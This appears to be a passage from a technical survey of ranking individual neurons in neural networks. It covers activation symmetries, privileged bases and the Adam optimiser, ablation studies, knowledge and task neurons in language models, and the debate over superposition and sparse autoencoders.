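If a score changes when a neuron's activation is negated, two networks that compute exactly the same function can get different neuron rankings. For average precision and IoU, scoring both the activation and its negative and keeping the higher value fixes this.

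Another difficulty with gated neurons is that a positive activation can come from two positive factors or two negative ones. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, recorded the signs of both factors for every neuron of OLMo-7B, an open language model, on about 20 million tokens. One neuron in the last layer has an output vector that promotes the word "again". Its gate was positive and the other factor negative in 67.7 percent of cases, even though its two input vectors are similar, which would suggest that the factors usually have the same sign.

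The neuron's connection with "again" was clearest when both factors were negative, as they were 17.3 percent of the time, for example after "once". The largest positive activations came when both factors were positive, and the researchers saw no pattern in those cases. A list of top activations would therefore have missed the neuron's most interpretable behaviour. Anyone scoring gated neurons for a concept should record both factors and, if the data allow, score the four sign combinations separately.

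### Which units have a fixed identity

The same reasoning applies to every kind of neuron that researchers rank. Apart from the order of the neurons, which is always arbitrary, the following can change without altering the network's output:

| Unit | What can change |
|---|---|
| Hidden unit of a fully connected network, or channel, with ReLU | Scale |
| Hidden unit with a sigmoid | Sign, if the next layer's constants change too |
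| LSTM unit | Sign |
| MLP neuron with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in GPT-2 and BERT | Nothing |
| Gated MLP neuron | Scale and sign |
| Value inside an attention head | Any invertible mixture within the head |
| Residual dimension | Any rotation of the whole stream |

The sign of an LSTM unit is arbitrary because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u). Reversing the sign of a unit's candidate content reverses its cell and hidden states, and reversing the weights applied to the hidden state cancels the change. This is why a tense neuron in one translation network could correlate at −0.69 with its counterpart in another. The gates still act on each coordinate separately, which rules out rotations.

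A sigmoid unit's sign can be reversed without changing the network's output because σ(−u) = 1 − σ(u), where σ is the sigmoid. Reversing the signs of the unit's incoming weights and constant turns an activation of a into 1 − a, and the next layer can compensate if the signs of the unit's outgoing weights are also reversed and the next layer's constants are adjusted. Godfrey and colleagues considered only linear changes, which exclude these adjustments. The reversal can change the effect of zero ablation and the value of gradient times activation, unlike in a gated neuron, because an activation of zero now corresponds to a different state of the unit. It does not change the effect of mean ablation.

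Each attention head takes a weighted average of value vectors from different positions and multiplies the result by an output matrix. No nonlinear function acts on the individual values, so one can mix the dimensions within a head and reverse the mixture in the output matrix without changing the head's output. Ranking the 64 dimensions of a BERT head is therefore much less justified than ranking MLP neurons, even though those dimensions are often called neurons too.

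### Why the residual stream is a partial exception

Every block of a transformer reads from the residual stream through one set of weights and writes to it through another, so the weights can compensate for any rotation of the stream. The normalisation step divides the stream's vector by its size, which a rotation does not change. Single coordinates of the stream should therefore be no more meaningful than random directions.

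In practice, some coordinates stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a language model with 200 million parameters in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had absolute values above 6 on some tokens, far outside the usual range. If the model represented features by random directions, each coordinate would get only about 1/√1,280, or 3 percent, of a feature's magnitude.

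They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and more extreme values raise it. If the features pointed in random directions, the kurtosis should be near 3. The real activations had a much higher kurtosis, but a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3. A low kurtosis would not prove that the coordinates are arbitrary, because features could have bell-shaped activations along privileged axes.

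Layer normalisation does not explain the outliers. The standard version treats the coordinates slightly differently from one another, but the outliers persisted in a model with a version that treats them all alike. Rounding errors were also an unlikely cause, since rotating the whole trained model hardly changed its loss. The researchers then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. These models performed as well as the original and had a kurtosis near 3 in the stream, so a transformer does not need a privileged basis there.

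That left the optimiser as the most likely cause. Most transformers are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by about the same amount. A gradient of (1, 0) gives a step of length 1, in units of the learning rate. The same gradient turned by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71), gives a step of (1, 1), of length 1.41. Ordinary gradient descent takes a step of the same length in both cases.

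Later experiments make a strong case that Adam was responsible, which Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent and momentum. The model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

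Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same contrast in versions of GPT-2, with a kurtosis of 140 for Adam and about 3 for gradient descent. Their models trained by gradient descent performed worse, so this comparison alone couldn't rule out that the outliers help. They therefore built a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients before rescaling them, which removed the outliers without making the model worse.

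The optimiser may also affect coordinates inside attention heads. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but had different rotations inside their heads. The pairs diverged on the first step under Adam but stayed matched under gradient descent. Singh proves that Muon, a newer optimiser, treats rotated versions alike, as gradient descent does. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that developers used a variant of Muon to pretrain the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2. The residual coordinates of such models may be less privileged, but developers typically still train the embeddings with Adam, so some privilege might remain.

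A coordinate can be unusually large without being meaningful. Kaul and colleagues observed that the outliers appeared in the same coordinates whatever the input, and suspect that these outliers represent no feature of the text. A ranking by raw difference of means can still place these coordinates higher because of their large scale.

Researchers disagree about whether the remaining coordinates have stable meanings. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that similar response patterns recur along single residual coordinates in separately trained models. The alignment is partial, and convolutional networks come much closer to the best possible alignment. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70M and concluded that their residual bases differ, to a first approximation, by a random rotation.

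Part of the evidence for a random rotation is weak. The study measured how far the best-fitting rotation between two models is from no rotation, and found the distance expected by chance. But the distance would be almost the same if the two models had identical axes in a different order, with arbitrary signs. Neither the architecture nor Adam fixes the order or the signs, so axes that recur across models would normally differ in this way. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

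The safest assumption when ranking the 768 dimensions of a BERT layer is that the axes are somewhat better than random directions. The random-rotation control tests this assumption for the concept being studied.

### Ablations in fully connected networks

The assumptions of neuron ranking fit fully connected networks well, because every hidden unit has its own activation function and exactly one activation per input. However, the direct evidence comes from very small networks and mostly from image classification.

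In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing). For CIFAR-10, they used four hidden layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 units. They averaged results over 50 random starting points each for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and 35 for CIFAR-10.

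They reduced each ReLU unit's activation to on or off, which makes the scores independent of scale, and compared three rankings. Entropy measures how much a unit varies between inputs. Mutual information measures how much its state reveals about the class:

I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y)

where T is the unit's state, Y is the class and H is entropy. The third score, Kullback–Leibler selectivity, measures how much the unit's behaviour for one class differs from its overall behaviour, and takes the class with the largest difference.

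These scores can rank units differently. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for exactly one class has a mutual information of 0.47 bits and a selectivity of 3.32 bits. A unit that is on for exactly five classes scores 1 bit on both, so it ranks higher than the first unit by mutual information but lower by selectivity.

When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of an MNIST network together, removing the units with the least mutual information unexpectedly did more damage than removing random ones, especially in networks trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training. This happened because units in the first layer had lower scores than those in the second, so removing the lowest-ranked units removed almost the entire first layer and left the second with almost no input.

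Within single layers of ReLU networks, removing units that scored high on mutual information or selectivity generally hurt accuracy more than removing low-scoring ones. The researchers describe the reversal of this trend across layers as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. They use it to explain why Morcos and colleagues had found that selective units were no more important than others. The practical lesson is to rank units within each layer first, and to compare layers only by a measured effect on the output.

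The results also varied by layer. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, about 70 of 250 units were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. In the fourth layer, about 250 of the 500 units had to be removed before classification failed completely, although 100 of them were enough for full accuracy, so those units were largely redundant. In the first layer, the rankings did little better than a random order, probably because the units were informative only in combination. The scores were also less reliable in networks with sigmoid units or batch normalisation.

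*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* used an even smaller network, with little room for redundancy. The network was an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLU units and 94.6 percent accuracy. The table gives the effect of removing single units from the first layer.

| Unit removed | Loss of overall accuracy | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 points | 1, 4, 7 and 9 lost over 80 points each |
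| 3 | 25.4 points | 5 gained 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 points | Mainly affected 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 points | Mainly affected 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 points | Little effect |

Four of the 20 units, including unit 6, hardly mattered. Even with only 20 units, there was some redundancy, because removing some pairs did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. For one pair, the network classified more than half of the images of the digit 6 correctly after either unit alone was removed, but wrongly after both were.

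The study also found that units whose incoming weights had changed more from their random starting distribution tended to be more important, and this held on average across 20 further networks. Weight change might therefore identify important units without ablation. But the scaling argument is a reason for caution, because one can multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10, and divide its outgoing weights by 10, without changing the network's output. The method may work here because all the units started with weights from the same distribution and trained under the same conditions.

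The optimiser can affect the scale of activations in fully connected networks too. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) compared Adam with gradient descent in a fully connected image classifier and found fewer outliers with gradient descent, although both learned at similar speeds. Standardising activations is therefore a sensible precaution even in simple networks.

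Each MLP block in a transformer is a fully connected network with one hidden layer, so evidence about MLP neurons is also evidence about fully connected networks, at a much larger scale. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each layer, compared with at most 500 in the classifiers above.

Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, and its loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They selected the activations again on each forward pass, whereas the CIFAR-10 layer needed only 70 of its 250 units, the same ones for every image. Their result therefore does not mean that a fixed 7.8 percent of the neurons would be enough.

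A transformer's MLP block also differs from an ordinary hidden layer because the residual stream carries information past it. Removing an entire layer from a fully connected classifier cuts off the input. If a ranking mistakenly concentrates on one layer, removing the top-ranked neurons may therefore do much less damage in a transformer, and the mistake is harder to notice.

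## Ranking neurons in transformers

The scores and tests used on other networks also work on transformers, but the researcher has to decide again which units to rank, where in the text to measure them, and how to compare units from different layers.

### Units and positions

Most early studies of transformers ranked dimensions of the residual stream, while most recent ones rank MLP neurons. The small version of BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions. Reading them before the first layer and after every layer gives 9,984 values per word.

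Those 9,984 values overlap heavily, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. Setting dimension 100 to zero after layer 6 therefore erases what all six layers added there, and layer 7 can add to it again. MLP neurons are the better default because zeroing one removes only that neuron's contribution, and because they have a privileged basis.

MLP neurons are the wrong units to rank for some tasks, because those tasks depend partly on attention. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained bilingual versions of GPT-2 on English and one of 15 other languages. Putting a translation in the other language before an English sentence changed how well a model distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical English. Ablations showed that attention units in the deep layers, not MLP neurons, controlled this influence.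 It is therefore worth ablating whole attention and MLP blocks before ranking units, to see which kind the task depends on.

Where in the text to measure a neuron's activation depends on the task. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) averages each neuron's activation over all the words of a passage, which suits a property of the whole text, such as how much it reads like a story. Averaging hides neurons that respond to single words, since an activation of 10 on one word in 100 and 0 on the rest becomes 0.1. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) measures activations only at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer, so it misses neurons that were active only at an earlier word.

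The direction of attention also affects where in a sentence researchers can find a concept. In "The note was out of tune", BERT's neurons at "note" can reflect the whole sentence, because BERT attends to words on both sides. GPT-style models attend only to earlier words, so their neurons at "note" cannot distinguish a musical note from a written one. A researcher looking for this concept has to examine the activations at a later word.

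Even at a fixed position, a ranking can change with the text before it. Issam's team found that the neurons active for English grammar were mostly in the middle layers when the sentence stood alone, and in the last layers when a translation preceded it.

### Comparing layers in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used integrated gradients to score the MLP neurons of two such models. Both had 12 layers of the same width and were trained on ImageNet. One was trained with labels from the start, while the other was first trained to fill in hidden patches. The layers with the most top-ranked neurons in one model had the fewest in the other, and vice versa.

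Wang and colleagues see this as a flaw in scoring neurons one at a time. It could also be a real difference, because the models learned in different ways. Ablating the same number of top neurons from each layer of both models would help decide between these explanations.

Their alternative is to look for a path, meaning a set with one neuron from each layer, and to score the whole set together. The joint score is

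score = (sum of the neurons' activations) × (average of the sum of their gradients)

where the average runs over steps that raise all the activations together from zero to their actual values. The search goes through the layers in order and at each one adds the neuron that gives the highest score. The researchers report that these paths influence the classification more than paths found by earlier methods, and that images of the same class tend to share neurons on their paths.

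A weakness of the formula is that it multiplies each neuron's activation by the other neurons' gradients as well as its own. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 1, and neuron B has an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0. Setting both to zero lowers the output by 1, but their joint score is (1 + 5) × (1 + 0) = 6. A neuron with no effect can therefore get onto the path because its activation is large. Multiplying each activation by only its own gradient, then adding the products, would give the correct value of 1.

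Requiring one neuron per layer is also a strong assumption for a transformer. The residual stream bypasses the MLP blocks, so a layer may contain no neuron that matters for a given image. As in fully connected networks, ablation effects are a safer way to compare layers than either score.

### Early results on BERT and XLNet

The first neuron rankings for transformers used probes developed for LSTMs. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues trained an elastic-net probe on the residual dimensions of all layers together. They found that small sets of neurons could predict linguistic labels, and that simple properties such as parts of speech needed fewer neurons than syntax. The neurons for different properties were more localised and separate in XLNet than in BERT.

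That contrast between the models is less certain than it looks, because the layers that contributed the most top neurons changed considerably in both models when Sajjad, Alam and their co-authors later standardised the activations. The 13 readings of one residual stream that the probe combines also contain many nearly identical neurons, so the location of its top neurons depends partly on its penalties.

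In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) measured how much neurons duplicate one another. They grouped neurons with strongly correlated activations, kept one from each group and trained classifiers on those. About 85 percent of the neurons in BERT and XLNet were redundant in this sense, and for any particular task at least 92 percent were dispensable. Classifiers that used at most 10 percent of the neurons kept 97 percent of the original performance.

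Some of this redundancy follows from the architecture, since neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream's contents. The researchers removed neurons only from the classifier's input, so the result does not show that the network itself could run without them.

Researchers then turned to MLP neurons, largely because of *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes an MLP neuron as working like a memory entry, whose input weights detect a pattern in the text and whose output weights add matching information to the residual stream.

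Expert units and skill neurons, both from this period, still appear in the literature. Suau and colleagues selected expert units by average precision from both attention and MLP blocks. Forcing the top experts for a concept to be active made the model write about that concept, so at least some of them could influence the output. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) searched only MLP neurons. It first adapted a model to a task by training a few extra input vectors while leaving the model's weights unchanged, then picked neurons whose activation at those vectors, compared with its average, predicted the correct label. Disturbing these skill neurons hurt the task much more than disturbing random ones, and similar tasks tended to have similar skill neurons.

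### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, asked whether a few MLP neurons in BERT store a single fact, such as that the capital of Ireland is Dublin. They wrote each fact in several different ways, hid the answer, and searched for neurons as follows:

1. For each sentence, score every MLP neuron by integrated gradients, using the probability of the correct answer as the output and zero as the baseline.
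2. Keep the neurons that score more than 20 percent of the highest score for that sentence.
3. Of these, keep only the neurons that recur in a large share of the sentences, initially 70 percent.

The last step removes neurons that respond to one particular wording. It left about four neurons per fact on average, but this figure is weak evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts, because the researchers adjusted the required share until the average was between two and five.

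Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. Both figures are relative, so a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.36. The same changes to neurons selected by activation alone shifted the probability by less than 2 percent, which is good evidence that neurons with high gradient scores have an unusual influence on the answer.

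Dai and colleagues then tried to edit facts by changing the neurons' output weights:

new output vector = old output vector − e(old answer) + 8 × e(new answer)

where e is the vector that BERT uses to represent a word. The model gave the new answer in 34 percent of cases. Making the same change to random neurons never succeeded. In another experiment, they erased whole relations, such as people's occupations, by setting the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero. For three of four relations, this more than doubled the model's perplexity on the relation's facts, with much smaller increases on other facts.

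The successful edits are weaker evidence than they seem that the neurons store facts. The formula adds the new answer's vector to the neuron's output, which directly favours that word whenever the neuron is active. Editing any neuron that is active on the prompt might therefore work, whatever it stored before. Random neurons are a weak control because many are barely active on the prompt. Neurons as active as the edited ones, but with low attribution, would have been a better comparison.

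Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) challenged the interpretation in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They applied the same search to grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these" before a noun, and found neurons for it as they did for facts. Changing these neurons shifted the model's probabilities, but usually not enough to change its preferred answer.

They also proposed stricter tests of editing. After a successful edit that changes the capital of Ireland to Rome, a model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Ireland", and give the new answer when a synonym replaces a word in the question. Edits made with a related method often failed such tests. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights store complex patterns of words, which do not amount to knowledge.

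The ablation results still hold despite this objection. A neuron that promotes "Dublin" after certain words can matter a lot for sentences containing those words. But calling it a "knowledge neuron" implies that it matters for the fact however the fact is worded, and the original search used only sentences with the same answer, all in the same direction. Anyone who ranks neurons for a fact should also test them on reversed and reworded questions.

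### Small sets with large effects

Han and colleagues tested whether different tasks use different neurons in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code, nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning. Each task consisted of matched prompts with different answers, such as "Ali just won the competition" and "Ali just lost the competition", each followed by a question about how Ali feels.

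They ranked the MLP neurons for each task by attribution patching and kept the top 0.1 percent (between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). They then ran a second task, replacing these neurons' activations with those from the other prompt of the pair. The table gives the average drop in accuracy on the second task.

| Source of the neurons | Other tasks of the same kind | Tasks of other kinds |
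|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9% | 2.5% |

The overall figure of 25.9 percent mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 pairs of related tasks. Giving each of the four kinds of task equal weight would reduce it to about 19 percent. The difference from unrelated tasks is large with either weighting, and it also appeared with zero and mean ablation.

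The neurons of related tasks might overlap because the tasks have similar answers. All nine arithmetic tasks end in a number, so neurons that promote numbers could serve all of them without doing any arithmetic. Reading the neurons just before the answer makes this more likely. Similar answers can't explain all of the overlap, though, because the physical tasks mostly have different answer words, such as "floats" and "absorbs", and still showed a fourfold difference.

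In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) got an even sharper result with a much smaller network, an eight-layer transformer they trained on step-by-step sudoku solutions in which each step places one digit in one cell. They looked for neurons that detect when a cell has only one possible digit left. For each cell, they scored every neuron in the last MLP block by taking its average activation when the cell had one possible digit left and subtracting its highest average activation for any other number of possible digits. Of the block's 3,456 neurons, 91 stood out clearly. Ten cells had two such neurons each, and the other 71 had one.

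They then took 1,000 boards with two such cells and mean-ablated the neurons of the cell the model was about to fill. The probability of the right digit in that cell fell by 0.59, and its logit fell by 11.4. The logit of the right digit in the other cell rose by 0.66. Because both cells are on the same board, general damage to the model cannot explain the difference.

These neurons control which cell the model fills next, while earlier layers determine the digit. Before the last MLP block, the right digit already ranked first among the nine options for its cell in 98.77 percent of cases, and the neurons raise the logits of all nine digits by nearly the same amount. The analysis of the neurons' output weights made this clear, which the ablation alone would not have done.

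### Tasks that involve many neurons

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found no such compact set for induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In the test, a model reads 128 random tokens and then the same tokens again. The induction gain is the average prediction loss on the first block minus the loss on the second, so a model that copies well has a large gain.

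Attention heads produce most of this gain. In GPT-2, five heads that attend to the earlier occurrence account for 61 percent of the gain, and ablating a group of 30 heads that includes them removes 95 percent of it. Wang ranked MLP neurons by how closely their output vectors align with the directions that the five heads read from the residual stream. This ranking uses only the weights. The table gives the share of the gain lost after mean ablation, with the median of five random sets from the same layers for comparison.

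| Neurons ablated | GPT-2 | Random, GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Random, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 3.4% | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 19.5% | 0.1% | 37.1% | 5.1% |

The result for 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 is convincing, because none of the random sets removed more than 0.9 percent and the loss on ordinary text hardly changed. The larger figure for Pythia is harder to interpret. The ablation in Pythia also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.42, compared with 0.09 when random neurons were ablated, so part of the effect may be general damage to the model.

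A ranking from weights may also overstate how widely the task spreads across neurons, because a neuron whose weights point in exactly the right direction can still be inactive on these sequences. Ranking the same neurons by attribution patching would show whether ablating a smaller set can reduce performance as much.

Liu and colleagues found a similarly large number of neurons for narrative. They selected every MLP neuron whose average activation had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with ratings of how story-like a text was. This gave 2,534 neurons in GPT-2 (6.9 percent), 3,470 in Gemma-2-2B (1.4 percent) and 4,157 in Llama-3.1-8B (0.9 percent). They then ablated each set on 394 texts not used in the selection. Ablation tended to raise the model's loss more on more story-like texts, with correlations of 0.84, 0.65 and 0.65 respectively. Ablating random sets of the same size gave correlations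 close to zero.

This is good evidence that the sets matter more for stories than for other texts. But the cut-off of 0.5 determined the sets' size, and Liu and colleagues did not look for the smallest set with the same effect. Part of the correlation may also come from genre, since it was much weaker among fables, which are about equally story-like. Stories share features such as past-tense verbs and names, so a neuron that responds to any of these could pass the cut-off.

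### Neurons that hinder a task

Some neurons have a negative score because they push the output away from the right answer. Han and colleagues ranked only neurons with positive scores. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds on four tasks, from recognising names to commonsense reasoning.

They turned each task into multiple-choice questions and scored MLP neurons by integrated gradients. For the output, they used the probability of the right option relative to the three wrong ones, so that a neuron that favours all four options equally scores zero. A model can guess right by chance, so they asked each question three times with the options in a different order and added up the scores. They used only five questions per task to select the 100 most helpful and the 100 most hindering neurons, then tested those neurons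 on 100 other questions.

The table gives the average change in accuracy, relative to the intact model, from silencing neurons (setting them to zero) or doubling their activations.

| Model | Silence helpful | Double hindering | Double helpful | Silence hindering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | −42.1% | −44.6% | +14.3% | +10.8% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | −46.0% | −28.9% | +19.3% | +19.3% |
| LLaMA 2-13B | −22.8% | −26.0% | +7.9% | +3.7% |

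All 12 changes went in the predicted direction, while random neurons had almost no effect. One hundred neurons are about 0.03 percent of the MLP neurons in the smaller models. The best evidence that the silenced neurons hinder these tasks is that silencing them improved accuracy on new questions.

Li and colleagues also argue that the two kinds work together, because changing a mixture of both had larger effects than changing either kind alone. Their comparison can't show this, because they tried mixtures from all helpful to all hindering in steps of 10 percent and reported the best one for each task. The options included both extremes, so the best mixture could never do worse than either kind alone. They could fix this by choosing the proportions on one set of questions and testing them on another.

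A neuron is also "hindering" only for a particular task, because it can help with another. The ranking should keep the sign of the score, since ranking by absolute value mixes helpful and hindering neurons. If one neuron adds 3 to the right answer's logit and another subtracts 3, ablating both can leave the output unchanged.

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) found in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* that removing neurons that seemed relevant to a task sometimes improved performance on it. They trained four small transformers to predict text, zeroed the weights of neurons whose activity distinguished agents (those who perform an action) from other roles, and then trained the models to answer questions about who did what in a sentence. Scores on questions about agents fell by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smallest models, but rose by 1.9 points in the third and by 14.4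 in the largest, which has 57 million parameters excluding embeddings.

These figures come from a single training run per model and probably from few questions. The scores are all multiples of 1/104, to within rounding, which suggests there were about 104 questions on agents. If so, the two losses amount to three and two questions, and the largest gain to 15. Because the models were trained on the task after the ablation, the gain may come from a luckier training run rather than from removing interfering neurons.

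Repeats on larger models, with five runs each and no training after the ablation, support a more modest conclusion.

| Model | Agent neurons ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M parameters | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-2, 355M | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Pythia, 70M | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| Pythia, 160M | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| Pythia, 410M | +0.5 | +0.1 |

In both families, the effect shrinks to about zero as the models get larger. The 0.5-point gain in the largest Pythia model is well within the variation between runs. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that larger models represent agents in a more distributed way. That is plausible, but it does not hold for every role, because ablating the neurons for time expressions had a larger effect in the bigger GPT-2 model (−3.9 points) than in the smaller one (−0.5).

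### When a small set is enough

These tasks differ most clearly in whether they depend mainly on MLP neurons or on attention. Induction requires moving information from an earlier position to the current one, which only attention can do. Naming who receives an object also requires this, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that ablating the selected MLP neurons had no effect on that task. A long list of weak neurons may therefore mean that the researcher ranked the wrong kind of unit.

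The number of neurons needed also depends on how broad the behaviour is. One or two neurons can control whether a sudoku model fills a particular cell, and six can help Llama-3.1-8B continue correctly after "an", because each of these is a narrow decision that recurs in the same form. How much a text resembles a story affects the prediction of nearly every word, in many different ways, so a handful of neurons is unlikely to account for it.

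Position in the network probably contributes. The sudoku neurons are in the last MLP block, so no later layer can make up for their loss. When a neuron in an early layer is lost, later layers may recover the missing information from other neurons. Training on a single kind of puzzle may also have given the sudoku model spare neurons for each cell, which a model of general text would not have.

These explanations are hard to separate because the studies used different methods. Han and colleagues inserted activations from a prompt with a different answer, which pushes the model towards that answer and can therefore have a large effect with fewer neurons than mean ablation, which only removes information. The studies also ranked neurons by gradients, by correlations or by weights alone, and a poor ranking makes any task look spread across many neurons.

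Han and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, because they used one method for all 46 tasks. The weak effect of the social-reasoning neurons (7.9 percent) might mean that social reasoning involves more neurons than arithmetic does. But they never ablated a task's own neurons on that task, so it might equally mean that the nine social tasks have less in common with each other. Ablating each task's own neurons on new examples, in sets of increasing size, would distinguish these explanations. Tasks could then be compared by how many neurons must be ablated to halve accuracy.

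## Whether single neurons are the right unit in transformers

MLP neurons form a privileged basis, which gives each neuron a fixed identity, but a neuron may still mean several things, and a task may depend on many neurons. Around 2023, many researchers switched from studying neurons to studying features learned by sparse autoencoders. In 2026, several groups argued that the switch had been premature.

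The debate is confusing partly because someone who defends neurons as the right unit may mean that people can describe what neurons do, that a model needs only a few of them for each input, or that it needs only a few for a whole task. Suppose a model has 10,000 neurons, each with one easily described job, and uses ten of them for any one question. The first two claims hold for this model, but a task made up of 1,000 different questions may need all 10,000 neurons.

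### The case against neurons

The main theoretical argument, from *Toy Models of Superposition*, is that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, as long as the features rarely occur together.

For example, suppose a layer has four neurons but needs to represent six unrelated features. Four neurons form six different pairs, so the network can give each feature its own pair and switch on both neurons when the feature is present. If feature A has neurons 1 and 2, a unit in the next layer can detect it by computing

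A = ReLU(neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1)

When A is the only feature present, the result is 1. When any other single feature is present, at most one of the two neurons is on, and the result is 0.

The code fails when one other feature switches on neuron 1 and another switches on neuron 2, which falsely signals that A is present. If each feature is present on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, this happens on about one in 2,500 inputs. If each is present on half of all inputs, it happens on 56 percent of the inputs without A. Superposition therefore suits rare features, and most things that text can mention are rare.

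Each neuron in this layer responds to three unrelated features, so its strongest inputs look like a random mixture. A ranking of neurons for feature A would correctly put neurons 1 and 2 at the top. But ablating them would also remove four of the other five features, so the ranking would fail a test of specificity.

Early evidence from language models seemed to fit this picture. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Cammarata recalls that about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Huang and colleagues later tested some of the explanations with interchange interventions.

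*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists further reasons why the field moved away from neurons, including a finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) that the explanation of a neuron changes with the dataset. Superposition would explain this. In the example above, neuron 1 looks like a clean detector of A in any dataset that lacks the two other features it represents, and like a detector of something else in a dataset that lacks A.

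Gurnee and colleagues found mixed evidence in the Pythia models. In the early layers, sparse combinations of neurons represented many features in superposition. The middle layers seemed to have neurons dedicated to higher-level features of the context, but this evidence comes from probes and doesn't prove that the neurons are dedicated. The right unit may therefore depend on the layer. Larger models represented features more sparsely on average, but not every feature followed this trend.

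On theoretical grounds, Linsefors (2026) takes the other side in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. The stream needs compression much more, since BERT, for instance, has 48 times as many MLP neurons as residual dimensions. Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would produce too much noise, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. If this is right, people may have mistaken good evidence about the residual stream for evidence about neurons.

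### What sparse autoencoders offer and what they cost

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It takes an activation vector x, turns it into a long list of features f, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constants b and c are learned. In the classic version, training minimises

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × Σ f

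The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second keeps the features small, so that most of them are zero on any one input. In the example with four neurons, a good autoencoder would learn six features, one for each pair. Researchers can then score, rank and ablate features just as they do neurons.

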